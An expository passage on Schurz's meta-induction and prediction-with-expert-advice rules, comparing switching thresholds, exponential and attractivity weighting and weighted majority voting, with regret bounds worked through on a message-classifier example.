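The proof does not depend on how the rule chooses which predictor to follow. Adding a switching threshold, a significance test or a restriction to recent rounds does not help, because the rule is still deterministic. The example also shows that the factor m in the greedy bound is unavoidable for these rules, since a rule that errs in all n rounds makes about k times as many mistakes as the best predictor. In the worst case, imitate-the-best is as good as any deterministic rule that follows one predictor at a time.

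Thorn and Schurz call predictors that behave this way systematic deceivers, and imagine them as clairvoyants who know every event in advance and deliberately predict it wrongly whenever the chooser follows them. A majority vote of three such deceivers would always be right, because at most one errs in any round.

### How realistic the deceivers are

Because the rule is deterministic, one can write out the whole sequence that defeats it before the game begins, so the impossibility proof requires no clairvoyant or malicious opponent. Suppose imitate-the-best chooses among three predictors, A, B and C, and breaks ties in that order. It fails if the predictors take turns erring, with A wrong in rounds 1, 4 and 7, B in rounds 2, 5 and 8, C in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and so on. The rule follows each predictor in the rounds when that predictor errs, so it is never right, while each predictor is right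 two thirds of the time. However, the errors have to match the rule's choices round after round, and a long run of such matches is very unlikely in data produced without regard to the rule.

Ordinary bad luck does not produce this pattern either. If a classifier leads because it has been lucky, its accuracy falls back to its true level after the company adopts it, and that level may still be as good as any other classifier's. A deceiver's accuracy falls to zero when the company adopts it and recovers as soon as the company drops it.

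Such a reversal becomes plausible when following a predictor affects how well it does. Schurz's example is the stock market in a bubble economy. A share with an excellent record attracts buyers, their purchases push the price higher, and the last buyers lose money when it collapses. However, one saver who copies the most successful fund will not move the market, and will lose money this way only if many others follow the same fund at the same time. A bubble also bursts only once, unlike a systematic deceiver, which fails every time.

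In other cases it is the events that react, as when senders of harmful messages adapt them to the classifier in use.

How to interpret regret depends on whether anything reacts to the company's choice. If the sequence was fixed beforehand, as in the rotation, a company that had stayed with A would have been right two thirds of the time. If the predictors are true deceivers, that company would have been wrong in every round, just as A was wrong whenever the rule followed it.

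A milder and more realistic case shows the same thing. Suppose each of three classifiers is right on 95 per cent of messages when it is not in use, but only 90 per cent when it is, because senders adjust their wording to it. Imitate-the-best will use each classifier about a third of the time, so each will have a record near 93.3 per cent. The company will be right on 90 per cent, and its regret will grow by 3.3 points per hundred messages. Yet it would also have been right on 90 per cent if it had kept the same classifier throughout. The classifiers' records are higher because they include messages labelled when senders were not trying to get past them.

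## Schurz's switching threshold

A company that keeps changing classifiers over a lead of one message could decide to switch only for a larger lead. Schurz's 2008 article includes a rule of this kind, which Thorn and Schurz call ε-meta-induction. The switching threshold, ε (epsilon), is a small positive number. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), Schurz describes the rule as a cautious version of imitate-the-best that changes its favourite only if the new one's success rate exceeds the old one's by ε.

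1. In round 1 the rule follows the first predictor on its list.
2. After each round it finds the predictor with the highest success rate, and subtracts the incumbent's success rate from it.
3. If the difference is more than ε, that predictor becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the old one stays.

Schurz's wording does not specify whether to switch when a rival leads the current favourite by exactly ε. The calculations below assume no switch in that case, so setting ε to 0 gives the version of imitate-the-best that keeps its favourite in a tie.

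With ε = 0.01, a challenger needs a lead of more than 10 points after 1,000 messages. A has 951 points and B has 950, so a company stays with whichever one it has been using, and two companies with the same records can use different predictors. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has it too, because at 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which it was before. A predictor that has just been replaced is more than ε behind and must get more than ε ahead to return, which takes a swing of more than 20 points on a record of about 1,000 messages.

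### The two rules on the same messages

Suppose A and B each have 950 points after 1,000 messages, and the company is using A. On the next six messages where they disagree, they take turns being right, starting with B. The table compares the threshold rule, with ε = 0.01, to the version of imitate-the-best that uses A when the scores are tied.

| Disagreement | B's lead before it | Right classifier | Imitate-the-best follows | Threshold rule follows |
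|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | A | B | A |
| 3 | 0 | B | A | A |
| 4 | 1 | A | B | A |
| 5 | 0 | B | A | A |
| 6 | 1 | A | B | A |

Imitate-the-best is wrong on all six messages. The threshold rule is right on three. It keeps A throughout because B's lead never reaches a tenth of what a switch requires.

The threshold also helps in the case where one classifier did better by day and the other by night. If each shift brings 1,000 messages, one shift changes the lead by 40. A lead of 40 is more than one percentage point only during the first 4,000 messages. After that, a company with ε = 0.01 keeps the same classifier day and night and is right on 95 per cent of messages, compared with 93 per cent for imitate-the-best.

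For the first 99 messages, however, the threshold rule makes the same choices as imitate-the-best without a threshold. If one classifier leads another by one message after n rounds, their success rates differ by 1/n, and this difference exceeds 0.01 as long as n is below 100.

This delay occurs with the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, when A always predicts 1 and B always predicts 0. Imitate-the-best is wrong in every round. With ε = 0.05, the threshold rule is also wrong in each of the first 21 rounds. B then leads A by 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too little for a switch. The rule stays with A from then on and is right in half of the remaining rounds. Its regret stays at 10 or 11 points however long the game lasts.

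### A guarantee for nearly equal leaders

Schurz's theorem about imitate-the-best requires one predictor to take the lead and keep it. A and B in the last example don't meet this condition, because they overtake each other forever. Thorn and Schurz, citing the second theorem of the 2008 article, say that one-favourite rules can also be optimal in the long run when there is a finite set of "ε-best" players.

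One way to make this precise is to call a group of predictors ε-best from round n_B onwards if two things are true after that round and after every later one:

- the success rates of any two members differ by at most ε;
- every predictor outside the group is more than ε behind the leader.

The members may overtake each other as often as they like. If such a group exists, then for every n

sucₙ(threshold rule) ≥ max sucₙ − ε − n_B/n

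The proof has two steps. First, the rule settles on one member of the group. If the incumbent after round n_B is an outsider, it is more than ε behind the leader, so the rule switches at once to the leader, which must be a member. If the incumbent is already a member, it stays. From then on, no classifier is ever more than ε ahead of the incumbent, so the rule never switches again.

Second, the rule copies this last favourite in every round after n_B, so the rule's success rate is at most n_B/n below the favourite's, just as with imitate-the-best. The favourite's success rate is at most ε below the leader's, which gives the other term.

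Suppose the group forms at round 400 and ε is 0.01. The rule's success rate is then at most 0.05 below the best after 10,000 rounds and at most 0.014 below it after 100,000. Both limits are 0.01 higher than those for imitate-the-best when one leader stays ahead from round 400 on. The bound never falls below 0.01, so this rule is "optimal" only to within ε. If the members' success rates converge on the same value, as they do in the sequence above, the actual shortfall still shrinks to zero.

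In return, the theorem covers many more games. An ε-best group eventually forms if each predictor's success rate settles to a long-run value and none of those values is exactly ε below the highest. Two classifiers that are both right on 95 per cent of messages in the long run meet this condition even if they keep swapping the lead.

### When the challenger's lead stays below ε

The ε in the bound can be a permanent loss. Suppose B, the incumbent, is right on 950 of every 1,000 messages and A is right on 958, so A's lead settles at 0.8 percentage points. If ε is one percentage point, the rule keeps B and makes 8 more errors per 1,000 messages than it would with A, for as long as the company runs both. At a million messages a day, that is 8,000 extra errors daily.

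The rule's regret grows without limit here even though both classifiers are perfectly steady and there is no hostile sender or odd sequence. In the same case, if the classifiers disagree on 3 per cent of messages and errors are independent from one message to the next, the random-walk formula for overtakings gives imitate-the-best an expected regret of only about two errors in total.

If errors are random, A may still be adopted by luck. After 1,000 messages, A's measured lead has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so a true lead of 0.8 shows up as more than 1.0 about 36 per cent of the time. After 100,000 messages, the chance is about 0.01 per cent. Once adopted, A will probably stay in use, since B would have to get a full point ahead to replace it. Two companies with the same pair of classifiers and threshold may therefore end up using different classifiers because of chance results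 in their first few thousand messages, and the company left with B is unlikely to correct the mistake later.

### Long records respond slowly

A threshold on success rates also becomes harder to pass as the record gets longer. Suppose the incumbent and the challenger have both been right on 95 per cent of 10,000 messages. The incumbent then drops to 85 per cent on new messages, perhaps because senders have found a wording it misses, while the challenger stays at 95.

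The challenger now gains 0.10 points per message on average. After t more messages its lead is 0.10t, but the success rates still average over the whole record of 10,000 + t messages. The rule switches when

0.10t/(10,000 + t) > 0.01

which happens after about 1,111 messages and 111 extra errors. At that moment the incumbent's success rate over its whole record is still 94 per cent, although it has been right on only 85 per cent of the last 1,111 messages.

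If the record was 100,000 messages long before the drop, the switch takes 11,111 messages and costs 1,111 extra errors. In general, if the record has N messages and the incumbent drops by d, the rule needs

t = εN/(d − ε)

further messages, and makes d × t extra errors while it waits. The delay is proportional to N. A company that has carefully kept its records for years will react more slowly than one that began last month.

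Smaller drops lead to more errors in total. If the incumbent falls by only 2 points, from 95 to 93 per cent, a record of 10,000 messages delays the switch by another 10,000, and the company makes 200 extra errors. If it falls by one point or less, the rule never switches, because the average difference approaches the size of the drop but never reaches it.

Imitate-the-best also counts every old message, but when the two records are level it switches as soon as the challenger gets ahead. It is slow only if the incumbent was ahead before its decline. If the incumbent had led by 100 messages, imitate-the-best would have needed 1,000 messages to abandon it, and the threshold rule 2,222. Discarding old results would shorten both delays but make the comparison noisier.

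### Counting errors instead of comparing rates

The company could instead set the threshold as a fixed number of messages, K, and switch when the incumbent's errors over the whole record exceed a challenger's by more than K. After n messages, the challenger's lead in success rate must then be greater than K/n, which shrinks as the record grows. With K = 100, this threshold is 10 percentage points after 1,000 messages, 1 point after 10,000 and 0.1 points after 100,000.

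The company could also use a threshold between these two, switching when the lead exceeds c√n messages, where c is a constant. The required difference in success rate is then c/√n. With c = 1, this is 3.2 percentage points after 1,000 messages, 1 point after 10,000 and 0.32 points after 100,000.

All three thresholds require a lead of 100 messages when the record is 10,000 messages long. The next table shows how many extra errors each allows when two classifiers have equal records and the incumbent then drops by 10 points.

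| Messages before the drop | Rate threshold (ε = 0.01) | Count threshold (K = 100) | Square-root threshold (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 100 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 111 | 100 | 105 |
| 100,000 | 1,111 | 100 | 321 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,111 | 100 | 1,005 |

The count threshold doesn't depend on the length of the record, so the challenger always needs about 1,000 messages to build up a lead of 100. With the square-root threshold, the delay still grows with the record, but a record 100 times as long makes the delay only about 10 times as long.

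Both alternatives also remove the permanent loss. When the challenger is steadily better by 0.8 points, the company switches to it after about 12,500 messages and 100 extra errors under the count threshold, or about 15,600 messages and 125 extra errors under the square-root threshold. The proof for ε-best groups still holds when K/n or c/√n replaces ε in both the definition of the group and the bound, so the bound on the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

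However, the new definition requires a group to stay within a narrowing band, and two equally accurate classifiers may fail to do so. If they disagree on a share r of messages, and their errors are independent from one message to the next, the lead of one over the other has a standard deviation of √(rn) after n messages. The lead will therefore exceed any fixed count K repeatedly. With r = 3 per cent, the standard deviation reaches 100 after about 333,000 messages, so a lead of that size could easily arise by chance.

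The same standard deviation can be used to compare how strict the thresholds are. At a disagreement rate of 3 per cent, the rate threshold requires a lead of 0.6 standard deviations after 100 messages, 5.8 after 10,000 and 18 after 100,000, so it is loosest when there is least evidence and becomes far too strict as evidence accumulates. The count threshold has the opposite fault, requiring 18 standard deviations after 1,000 messages and only 0.6 after a million. The square-root threshold requires 5.8 at every length of record. That is very strict, but it assumes c = 1, and the company can pick a smaller c.

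Schurz's rule uses success rates, which suits a theory about long-run averages. The square-root version seems better for a company that wants to react to a decline or pick up a small but lasting advantage. The count version is workable if the company expects to start a new record before leads due to chance grow large.

### The simulation with deceivers

None of these thresholds protects against systematic deceivers, which defeat every deterministic rule that follows one predictor at a time.

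In *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, Schurz simulates the threshold rule, with ε = 0.05, against four deceivers. The rule predicts the first event correctly and is wrong in every round after that. Its success rate falls towards zero, while the deceivers' mean success rate is 3/4, because exactly one of the four is wrong in each later round.

While the rule follows a deceiver, that deceiver's success rate falls and the other three rates rise. Once the best of them leads by more than 0.05, the rule switches to it. Schurz notes in the 2020 lectures that the size of these swings matches the switching threshold. After the pattern has settled, each deceiver's success rate should move between about 72 and 77 per cent, and the rule should keep each favourite for about 7 per cent of the rounds played so far, which is about 70 rounds at round 1,000 and 700 at round 10,000. A threshold makes switches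 rarer, but it doesn't help here because the rule is also wrong in every round between switches.

The same article shows a contrasting game in which one player is the best from about round 170 on. Plain imitate-the-best follows that player permanently, and its success rate converges to that player's.

In his 2019 book, Schurz calls the threshold rule "epsilon-cautious imitate the best". He also discusses a rule that detects and avoids deceivers. That rule has no predictor left to follow if they are all deceivers, so he looks for an access-optimal rule among those that weight several predictors.

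### Setting ε from sampling error

Schurz describes ε only as a small value. A company that mainly wants to avoid switching because of chance can set it from the sampling error of the comparison. When two classifiers are equally accurate, the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of √(r/n), where r is again the disagreement rate. The company can choose how many standard deviations it wants to see, written z, and set

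ε = z√(r/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives the following thresholds, in percentage points.

| Messages in the record | 1% disagreement | 3% disagreement | 9% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

If the classifiers disagree on 3 per cent of messages, a fixed ε of one point therefore suits a record of about 1,150 messages. It is about three times as strict as the company intended after 10,000 messages, and about nine times as strict after 100,000.

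If the company updates ε as the record grows, the required lead is z√(rn) messages, which is a square-root threshold with c = z√r. Since rn is roughly the number of disagreements so far, the company can skip estimating r and switch when the lead exceeds z times the square root of that number, which amounts to using McNemar's test as a switching rule.

A company that checks after every message needs a z higher than 1.96. Raising z to 3 makes chance switches much rarer, though only an anytime-valid test puts a firm limit on their probability. With z at 3 and a disagreement rate of 3 per cent, the threshold is 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 messages, 0.5 after 10,000 and 0.16 after 100,000.

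Sampling error indicates how easily chance could produce a given lead, but not how much harm a wrong choice would do. If a challenger is better by half a percentage point and the disagreement rate is the same, its expected lead passes the z = 3 threshold after about 10,800 messages, by which time the company has made 54 extra errors. Imitate-the-best would be expected to make only about three extra errors on the same messages, if errors on different messages are independent. A company with no other reason to avoid switching could reasonably choose a much smaller z.

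## Weighting and combining predictors instead of choosing one

Because deceivers defeat every deterministic one-favourite rule, Schurz turns to rules that combine several predictors. Such a rule gives each predictor P a weight wₙ(P) after round n and then predicts the weighted average:

predₙ₊₁(rule) = Σ wₙ(P)·predₙ₊₁(P) / Σ wₙ(P)

Suppose for now that the classifiers give graded outputs, so that their average is a valid prediction.

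### Two ways to set the weights

Attractivity weighting makes a predictor's weight equal to its lead over the rule itself, or zero if it has no lead:

wₙ(P) = max(0, sucₙ(P) − sucₙ(rule))

If the rule is ahead of every predictor, all the weights are zero and it falls back on a default, such as a guess.

Exponential weighting uses the total scores:

wₙ(P) = exp(η·Sucₙ(P)), with η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1))

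The number η, called the learning rate, controls how much an extra point raises a predictor's weight. Schurz puts the predictor's lead over the rule in the exponent instead of the predictor's total score. This divides every weight by the same number, so the weighted average does not change.

Suppose classifiers A, B and C have total scores of 951, 950 and 949 after 1,000 messages, and a company using attractivity weighting has scored 949.5. For exponential weighting, η is 0.094, so each extra point raises a classifier's weight by about 10 per cent. The classifiers give the next message 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

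| Classifier | Lead over the rule | Output | Share of weight (attractivity) | Share of weight (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.9 | 75% | 36.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% | 33.2% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0% | 30.3% |

Attractivity weighting predicts 0.825, and exponential weighting predicts 0.588, close to the plain average of 0.567. The attractivity weights are so uneven here because the rule's own score lies between those of B and C. If the rule had scored 940, the weights would have been 37, 33 and 30 per cent.

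Under exponential weighting, η shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a lead of a given size counts for less as the record grows, much as under the square-root threshold. If A's lead keeps growing steadily, the company's reliance still shifts to A, but gradually instead of in a single switch. For example, if A is better than B by half a percentage point, A's weight will typically be about 4 times B's after 10,000 messages and about 110 times B's after 100,000.

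### What the bounds guarantee

For any convex loss, any sequence of events and every n, the best predictor's success rate exceeds the rule's by at most

- √(m/n) under attractivity weighting
- 1.77 × √(ln m/n) under exponential weighting

With 5 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the worst-case limit on regret is about 0.022 per round for both methods, or 224 points in total. With 100 predictors, it is 0.100 for attractivity weighting and 0.038 for exponential weighting. Exponential weighting has the smaller limit with six or more predictors, and the difference grows quickly as predictors are added. Schurz reports simulations with Paul Thorn in which exponential weighting was better at avoiding large regrets over all possible sequences, while attractivity weighting did better on regular sequences because it drops inferior predictors faster.

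The proof for exponential weighting is short if the number of rounds n is known in advance and η stays fixed. It tracks W, the sum of the weights, which starts at m because each of the m weights starts at 1.

1. At the end, W is at least as large as the best predictor's weight, exp(η × best total score). So ln W has risen by at least η × (best total score) − ln m.
2. In each round, ln W rises by at most η × (weighted average of the predictors' scores) + η²/8. This is an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, and it holds because scores lie between 0 and 1.
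3. Because the loss is convex, the rule's own score in each round is at least the weighted average of the predictors' scores. Over n rounds, then, ln W rises by at most η × (rule's total score) + nη²/8.
4. Putting the two limits on ln W together and dividing by η gives regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the weights shift slowly toward the best predictor, and the second is large when η is large, because single rounds change the weights too much. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln m/n), and the regret is then at most √(n ln m/2). With 5 predictors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 90 points instead of 224.

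Part of the difference comes from not knowing n in advance, which means the rule has to lower η as it goes along. A larger part is due to Schurz's constant of 1.77, which is not the best available when n is unknown. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) cites a limit that amounts to √(n ln m) for scores between 0 and 1, or 127 points in the example.

The limit on regret is much lower still for classifiers that output bare labels and rarely disagree. When all of them give the same label, they and the rule all get the same score, so that round cannot add to the rule's regret. Step 2 then needs the η²/8 only for the other rounds. If each pair among three classifiers disagrees on 3 per cent of 10,000 messages, the three do not all agree on just 450 messages. Setting η for 450 rounds lowers the limit from 74 points to about 16, or 0.16 percentage points, which is about the size of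 the gaps between A, B and C.

### The exact worst case

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that the regret of exponential weighting can reach √(n ln m/2), so that limit cannot be lowered. They also prove that the regret of a broad family of rules that vary the learning rate over time can still reach two thirds of this amount, so varying the rate does not help much.

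A different kind of rule can do better, and mathematicians know by how much for small pools of predictors. They treat the problem as a game between a chooser, who picks a predictor at random using probabilities it sets, and an opponent, who decides which predictors will be right. In *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, Calder and Drenska (2026) solved the game for five predictors and a known number of rounds, n. When both sides play perfectly, the expected regret is about 0.692 × √n. The next table gives the values for 10,000 rounds.

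| Predictors | Regret under perfect play | Limit for exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 69 | 90 |

With up to four predictors, an optimal strategy for the opponent is to rank them by total score and toss a fair coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones will be right. In 2016 Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that this strategy would remain optimal, in the limit of long games, for any number of predictors. The conjecture is false for five, where the coin should decide between the predictors ranked first and third and those ranked second, fourth and fifth. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026), also by Calder and Drenska, proves that with six or more predictors, no fixed division by rank is optimal throughout the game. An optimal opponent must also consider how far apart the scores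 are, and nobody yet knows exactly how. For six predictors and 10,000 rounds, the paper's bounds put the regret between about 69 and 95.

In all the solved cases, every predictor is right with probability one half in every round. The chooser therefore cannot raise its expected score above one half per round, and its regret is the amount by which the luckiest predictor ends up above average. This means the worst case for a chooser is a pool of equally good predictors.

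The chooser's regret guarantee is weaker when the number of rounds isn't known in advance. For two predictors, Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* that the best possible guarantee holding after every round n is γ√n/2, where γ is about 1.31. Regret after 10,000 rounds can therefore be 65, compared with 40 when the number of rounds is known. This disadvantage nearly disappears for very large pools. Calder and Drenska describe a September 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues that, with m predictors, keeps regret close to √(n ln m/2) after every round without needing the number of rounds in advance.

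### Deceivers and raw success rates

Systematic deceivers do much less damage to a weighted average, because it does not follow any single predictor. Suppose three deceivers have the exponential weights in the first table, and in every round the one with the largest weight is wrong while the other two are right. Under the absolute loss, the rule loses 0.365 in the first of these rounds, whereas imitate-the-best would lose 1. The deceiver that erred then loses weight, another has the largest weight, and over time each errs in about a third of the rounds. The rule's average loss also approaches a third, because η shrinks and the weights become more nearly equal, so the deceivers do almost no better than the rule.

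An opponent can make the rule lose heavily in a round only by making predictors with a large share of the weight err then. Those errors also lower the predictors' scores, so these predictors cannot get far ahead of the rule.

Franklin's rule, as psychologists call it, uses the predictors' success rates as weights. Schurz shows that it is not access-optimal because it never stops giving weight to an inferior predictor. If one classifier is right on 90 per cent of messages and another on 60 per cent, their shares of the weight settle at 0.6 and 0.4. With bare labels as inputs and the absolute loss, the rule's success rate settles at 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent. Attractivity weighting drops the worse classifier as soon as its own success rate exceeds that classifier's, and exponential weighting shrinks the worse classifier's share towards zero.

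This fault does little harm when the classifiers have similar success rates. If two classifiers are right 95.5 and 95.0 per cent of the time, Franklin's rule is right about 95.25 per cent of the time. It makes about one more error per 400 messages than the better classifier, and this difference persists however long the rule is used.

A company may also want to add a classifier D to the pool after several months. D has no score for the earlier messages, and giving it zero points for them would leave it with almost no weight. Schurz's extension of exponential weighting, which uses an idea from Chernov and Vovk, gives D the rule's own score for those messages. The same bound then holds with the current pool size in place of m, and the gap still shrinks to zero as long as the pool grows more slowly than exponentially.

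### When the output must be yes or no

If the company must either block a message or deliver it, it cannot act directly on a weighted average of 0.588. Rounding the average to 1 brings back the problem of the rule whose label is always wrong. Three methods avoid this, but each has a drawback.

The company can draw its label at random, using the classifiers' weights as probabilities. If A outputs harmful while B and C output harmless, and the exponential weights are as before, the company blocks the message with probability 0.365. Its expected loss is then the weighted average of the classifiers' losses, so the regret bounds hold in expectation for any loss function, convex or not. The random draws add little variation to the number of errors, with a standard deviation of at most about 11 if 450 out of 10,000 messages need a draw.

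The guarantee holds only if the event does not depend on the current draw. Senders may know the weights and the results of all earlier draws, provided they write their message before the next one. A company that drew one classifier per day would break this condition, since senders could find out which one was in use before writing. Even with a fresh draw for each message, a blocked sender can try again. A harmful message that only A catches would get through at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.365³, or 95 per cent. Schurz does not accept random choice as an answer to Hume, also because of the condition on events.

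His own remedy is to use a group of k choosers, divided so that the share predicting 1 is as close as possible to the weighted average. With ten choosers and an average of 0.365, four predict 1 and six predict 0. The group's mean success rate satisfies the usual bound with an added loss of at most 1/(2k), which is 0.05 for ten choosers and 0.005 for a hundred. This holds even if events react to the predictions. But some members do worse than the mean, so each member benefits from the guarantee only if the group shares its gains. Investors could do this by pooling their money. A company deciding whether to block a single message cannot divide its decision in this way.

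A third possibility is weighted majority voting, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* recommends it as a method without randomness.

1. Every classifier starts with a weight of 1.
2. The company adds up the weights behind each label and uses the label with the larger total.
3. Once it knows the truth, it multiplies the weight of every classifier that was wrong by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1.

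Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong label, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. But it can never fall below the weight of the best classifier, which is β^L* after L* errors. It follows that the number of wrong votes is at most

(ln m + L* ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β))

The table compares this limit with those for other rules when the best classifier makes 49 errors.

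| Rule | 3 classifiers | 10 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 149 | 499 |
| Weighted majority, β = 0.75 | 113 | 122 |
| Random draw with the same weights, on average | 61 | 66 |

Voting removes most of the penalty for a large pool of classifiers, but its error bound multiplies the best classifier's error count, L*, by more than 2 for every β. The vote may therefore make more than twice as many errors as the best classifier. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* also gives the vote a regret bound of order √(n ln m) for n rounds and m classifiers. This bound cannot hold for a deterministic rule that outputs labels, because any such rule can have a regret of at least n/2 against Schurz's two constant predictors.

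### When a vote beats every member

On ordinary data, a vote can do better than all of the classifiers that take part in it. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 5 per cent of messages, and their errors are independent. A simple majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote is therefore wrong on about 0.7 per cent of messages, a seventh of the individual error rate. If the three always err on the same messages, the vote is wrong on 5 per cent and the company gains nothing by running all three.

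Real classifiers usually lie between these extremes. If their errors were independent, two classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate would disagree on 9.5 per cent of messages. If they disagree on only 3 per cent, each is wrong on 70 per cent of the messages that the other gets wrong. A vote of three such classifiers can be wrong on 3.5 to 6.5 per cent of messages. The low figure applies if all three are wrong whenever two are, as might happen with a new kind of fraud. The high figure applies if no classifier ever errs alone, because the vote then corrects no errors and each classifier is sometimes outvoted when it is right.

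The company can't tell from the pairwise disagreement rate whether voting helps, but it can find out by counting two kinds of message. The vote corrects A on messages that only A gets wrong, and mistakenly overrules A on messages that only A gets right. The vote is more accurate than A if there are more messages of the first kind. McNemar's test can be used to compare the two counts, as with any pair of classifiers.

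Voting works best when the classifiers are about equally accurate. If A is wrong on 1 per cent of messages and B and C are each wrong on 15 per cent, a simple majority vote is wrong on 2.5 per cent even if their errors are independent, so the company should use A alone.

For graded outputs and the square loss, there is an exact formula, which Thorn and Schurz take from Krogh and Vedelsby:

error of the average = average error − diversity

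Diversity here is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their mean. If the message in the first example is harmful, the outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 have square losses of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.27. The outputs' diversity is 0.082, and their plain average of 0.567 has a square loss of 0.188, which is lower than C's loss but higher than A's and B's.

Thorn and Schurz point out that a company should not look for classifiers that are as different as possible, though the formula might seem to suggest it. They explain that a wildly wrong predictor can always add diversity, but it raises the average error by more than the diversity.

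### How imitation can make a group less accurate

If errors are independent, a large group's majority vote can be far more accurate than its members. Thorn and Schurz simulated 10,000 players who each predicted a yes/no event 1,000 times and were wrong 47 per cent of the time, yet the majority was never wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem leads us to expect this result. About 4,700 players err in a typical round, with a standard deviation of 50, and the majority fails only if at least 5,000 do. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members if they are usually wrong. When the players were wrong 55 per cent of the time, the majority was wrong in every round.

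Thorn and Schurz then replaced all the independent players with meta-inductivists, who each made a prediction and could revise it after seeing everyone else's.

| Players (each wrong 47% of the time alone) | Average individual error | Error of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitate-the-best | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Imitate-the-best with ε = 0.05 | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Attractivity weighting, rounded to a label | 46.2% | 46.1% |

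Once one player had the highest success rate, the imitators all kept copying it however it performed later, so the majority's label was just that player's label. A threshold did not help, because the players still copied only a few favourites. Something similar could happen to the messaging company if the makers of B and C trained their classifiers to reproduce A's labels. All three success rates might stay near 95 per cent while the gain from voting disappeared.

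With graded predictions, the result was more mixed. When the average size of an independent player's error was 0.5, the error of the group's average was 0.005. When players used attractivity weighting to draw on each other's predictions, their individual errors fell to about 0.015, but the group's error rose to 0.011 as the group lost some of its diversity.

These simulations put meta-induction at one disadvantage, since the players are equally reliable and there is no expert to find. When Thorn repeated them with a minority of experts who were wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the players who weighted others by success came close to the experts' accuracy. The original simulations also make an independent crowd look more accurate than it would be in practice, because real predictors seldom err independently. When players were equally reliable and could see only their eight nearest neighbours,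 copying the neighbours' plain average did at least as well as weighting them by success, because most of the variation in the weights of near-equals is noise.

Thorn and Schurz conclude that meta-inductivists should be added to a group of independent predictors, not replace them. Thorn also tests a remedy for the chooser: including the crowd's unweighted average in the pool as another predictor. With two smaller changes, this made the meta-inductivists better than the independent players, or almost as good, in the situations that had been hardest for them. A company can do the same by entering the majority vote of A, B and C as a fourth classifier. Its weighting rule then has a guarantee relative to the vote as well as to each of the three classifiers, and going from three predictors to four raises the exponential bound by only 12 per cent.

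## How resistance to switching affects performance

A switching threshold makes switches between classifiers less frequent. Whether this helps depends on how much loss each switch causes and how often the competing classifier is better than the current one. We can calculate both effects for two classifiers and a threshold set as a number of successes.

### Switches between equal classifiers

Suppose A and B are equally accurate, and errors on different messages are independent. Over N disagreements, A's lead over B is a fair random walk that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each disagreement. The company switches when the challenger leads by h successes, which is the last section's count threshold with K = h − 1. When h = 1, this rule is the version of imitate-the-best that keeps the incumbent in a tie.

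We can find the expected number of switches from the incumbent's lead over the challenger, which also starts at 0. Each disagreement raises or lowers this lead by 1, and these changes average to 0. Each switch raises it by 2h, because a classifier that is h ahead replaces one that is h behind. The incumbent's average lead at the end is therefore 2h times the expected number of switches.

After N disagreements, the gap between the two classifiers averages √(2N/π). If the gap is h or more, the one ahead must be the incumbent, since otherwise the company would have switched. As long as h is small compared with √N, the incumbent's average final lead is then close to √(2N/π), and dividing by 2h gives

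expected switches ≈ √(N/2π)/h

For N = 10,000 disagreements, this is about 40 switches at h = 1 and about 4 at h = 10. If the classifiers disagree on 3 per cent of messages, it takes about 333,000 messages to produce that many disagreements. A service that handles a million messages a day would therefore make about 40 switches in eight hours at h = 1.

The switches tend to cluster because they happen only while the two totals are close. With h = 1, about one company in six would make fewer than 10 switches in 10,000 disagreements, and about one in twenty would make more than 100.

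### Why these switches cost no accuracy

When two classifiers are equally accurate, the one in use is right on half of their disagreements on average, regardless of past results. Every value of h therefore gives an expected 5,000 successes in 10,000 disagreements, as does never switching. In this case, hysteresis saves only the work that each switch requires, such as retesting the system.

The expected regret is also the same for every h. The classifier with the higher total finishes, by luck, about 40 points above 5,000 on average, so any rule that follows one classifier at a time has an expected regret of about 40.

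Fewer switches need not mean less regret, even though imitate-the-best loses one point at each overtaking, as shown earlier. With a threshold, the rule switches only after the incumbent has fallen h points behind. For two yes/no classifiers that start level, regret is h times the number of switches, plus the incumbent's current deficit if it is behind. Raising h from 1 to 10 gives a tenth as many switches, but each follows a loss of ten points instead of one.

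A threshold can affect accuracy if errors are not independent. It helps when the two classifiers take turns being right, as in the day and night example, but hurts when a classifier that has just done well tends to keep doing well, because the threshold delays the company's switch to that classifier.

### What delay costs when the challenger is better

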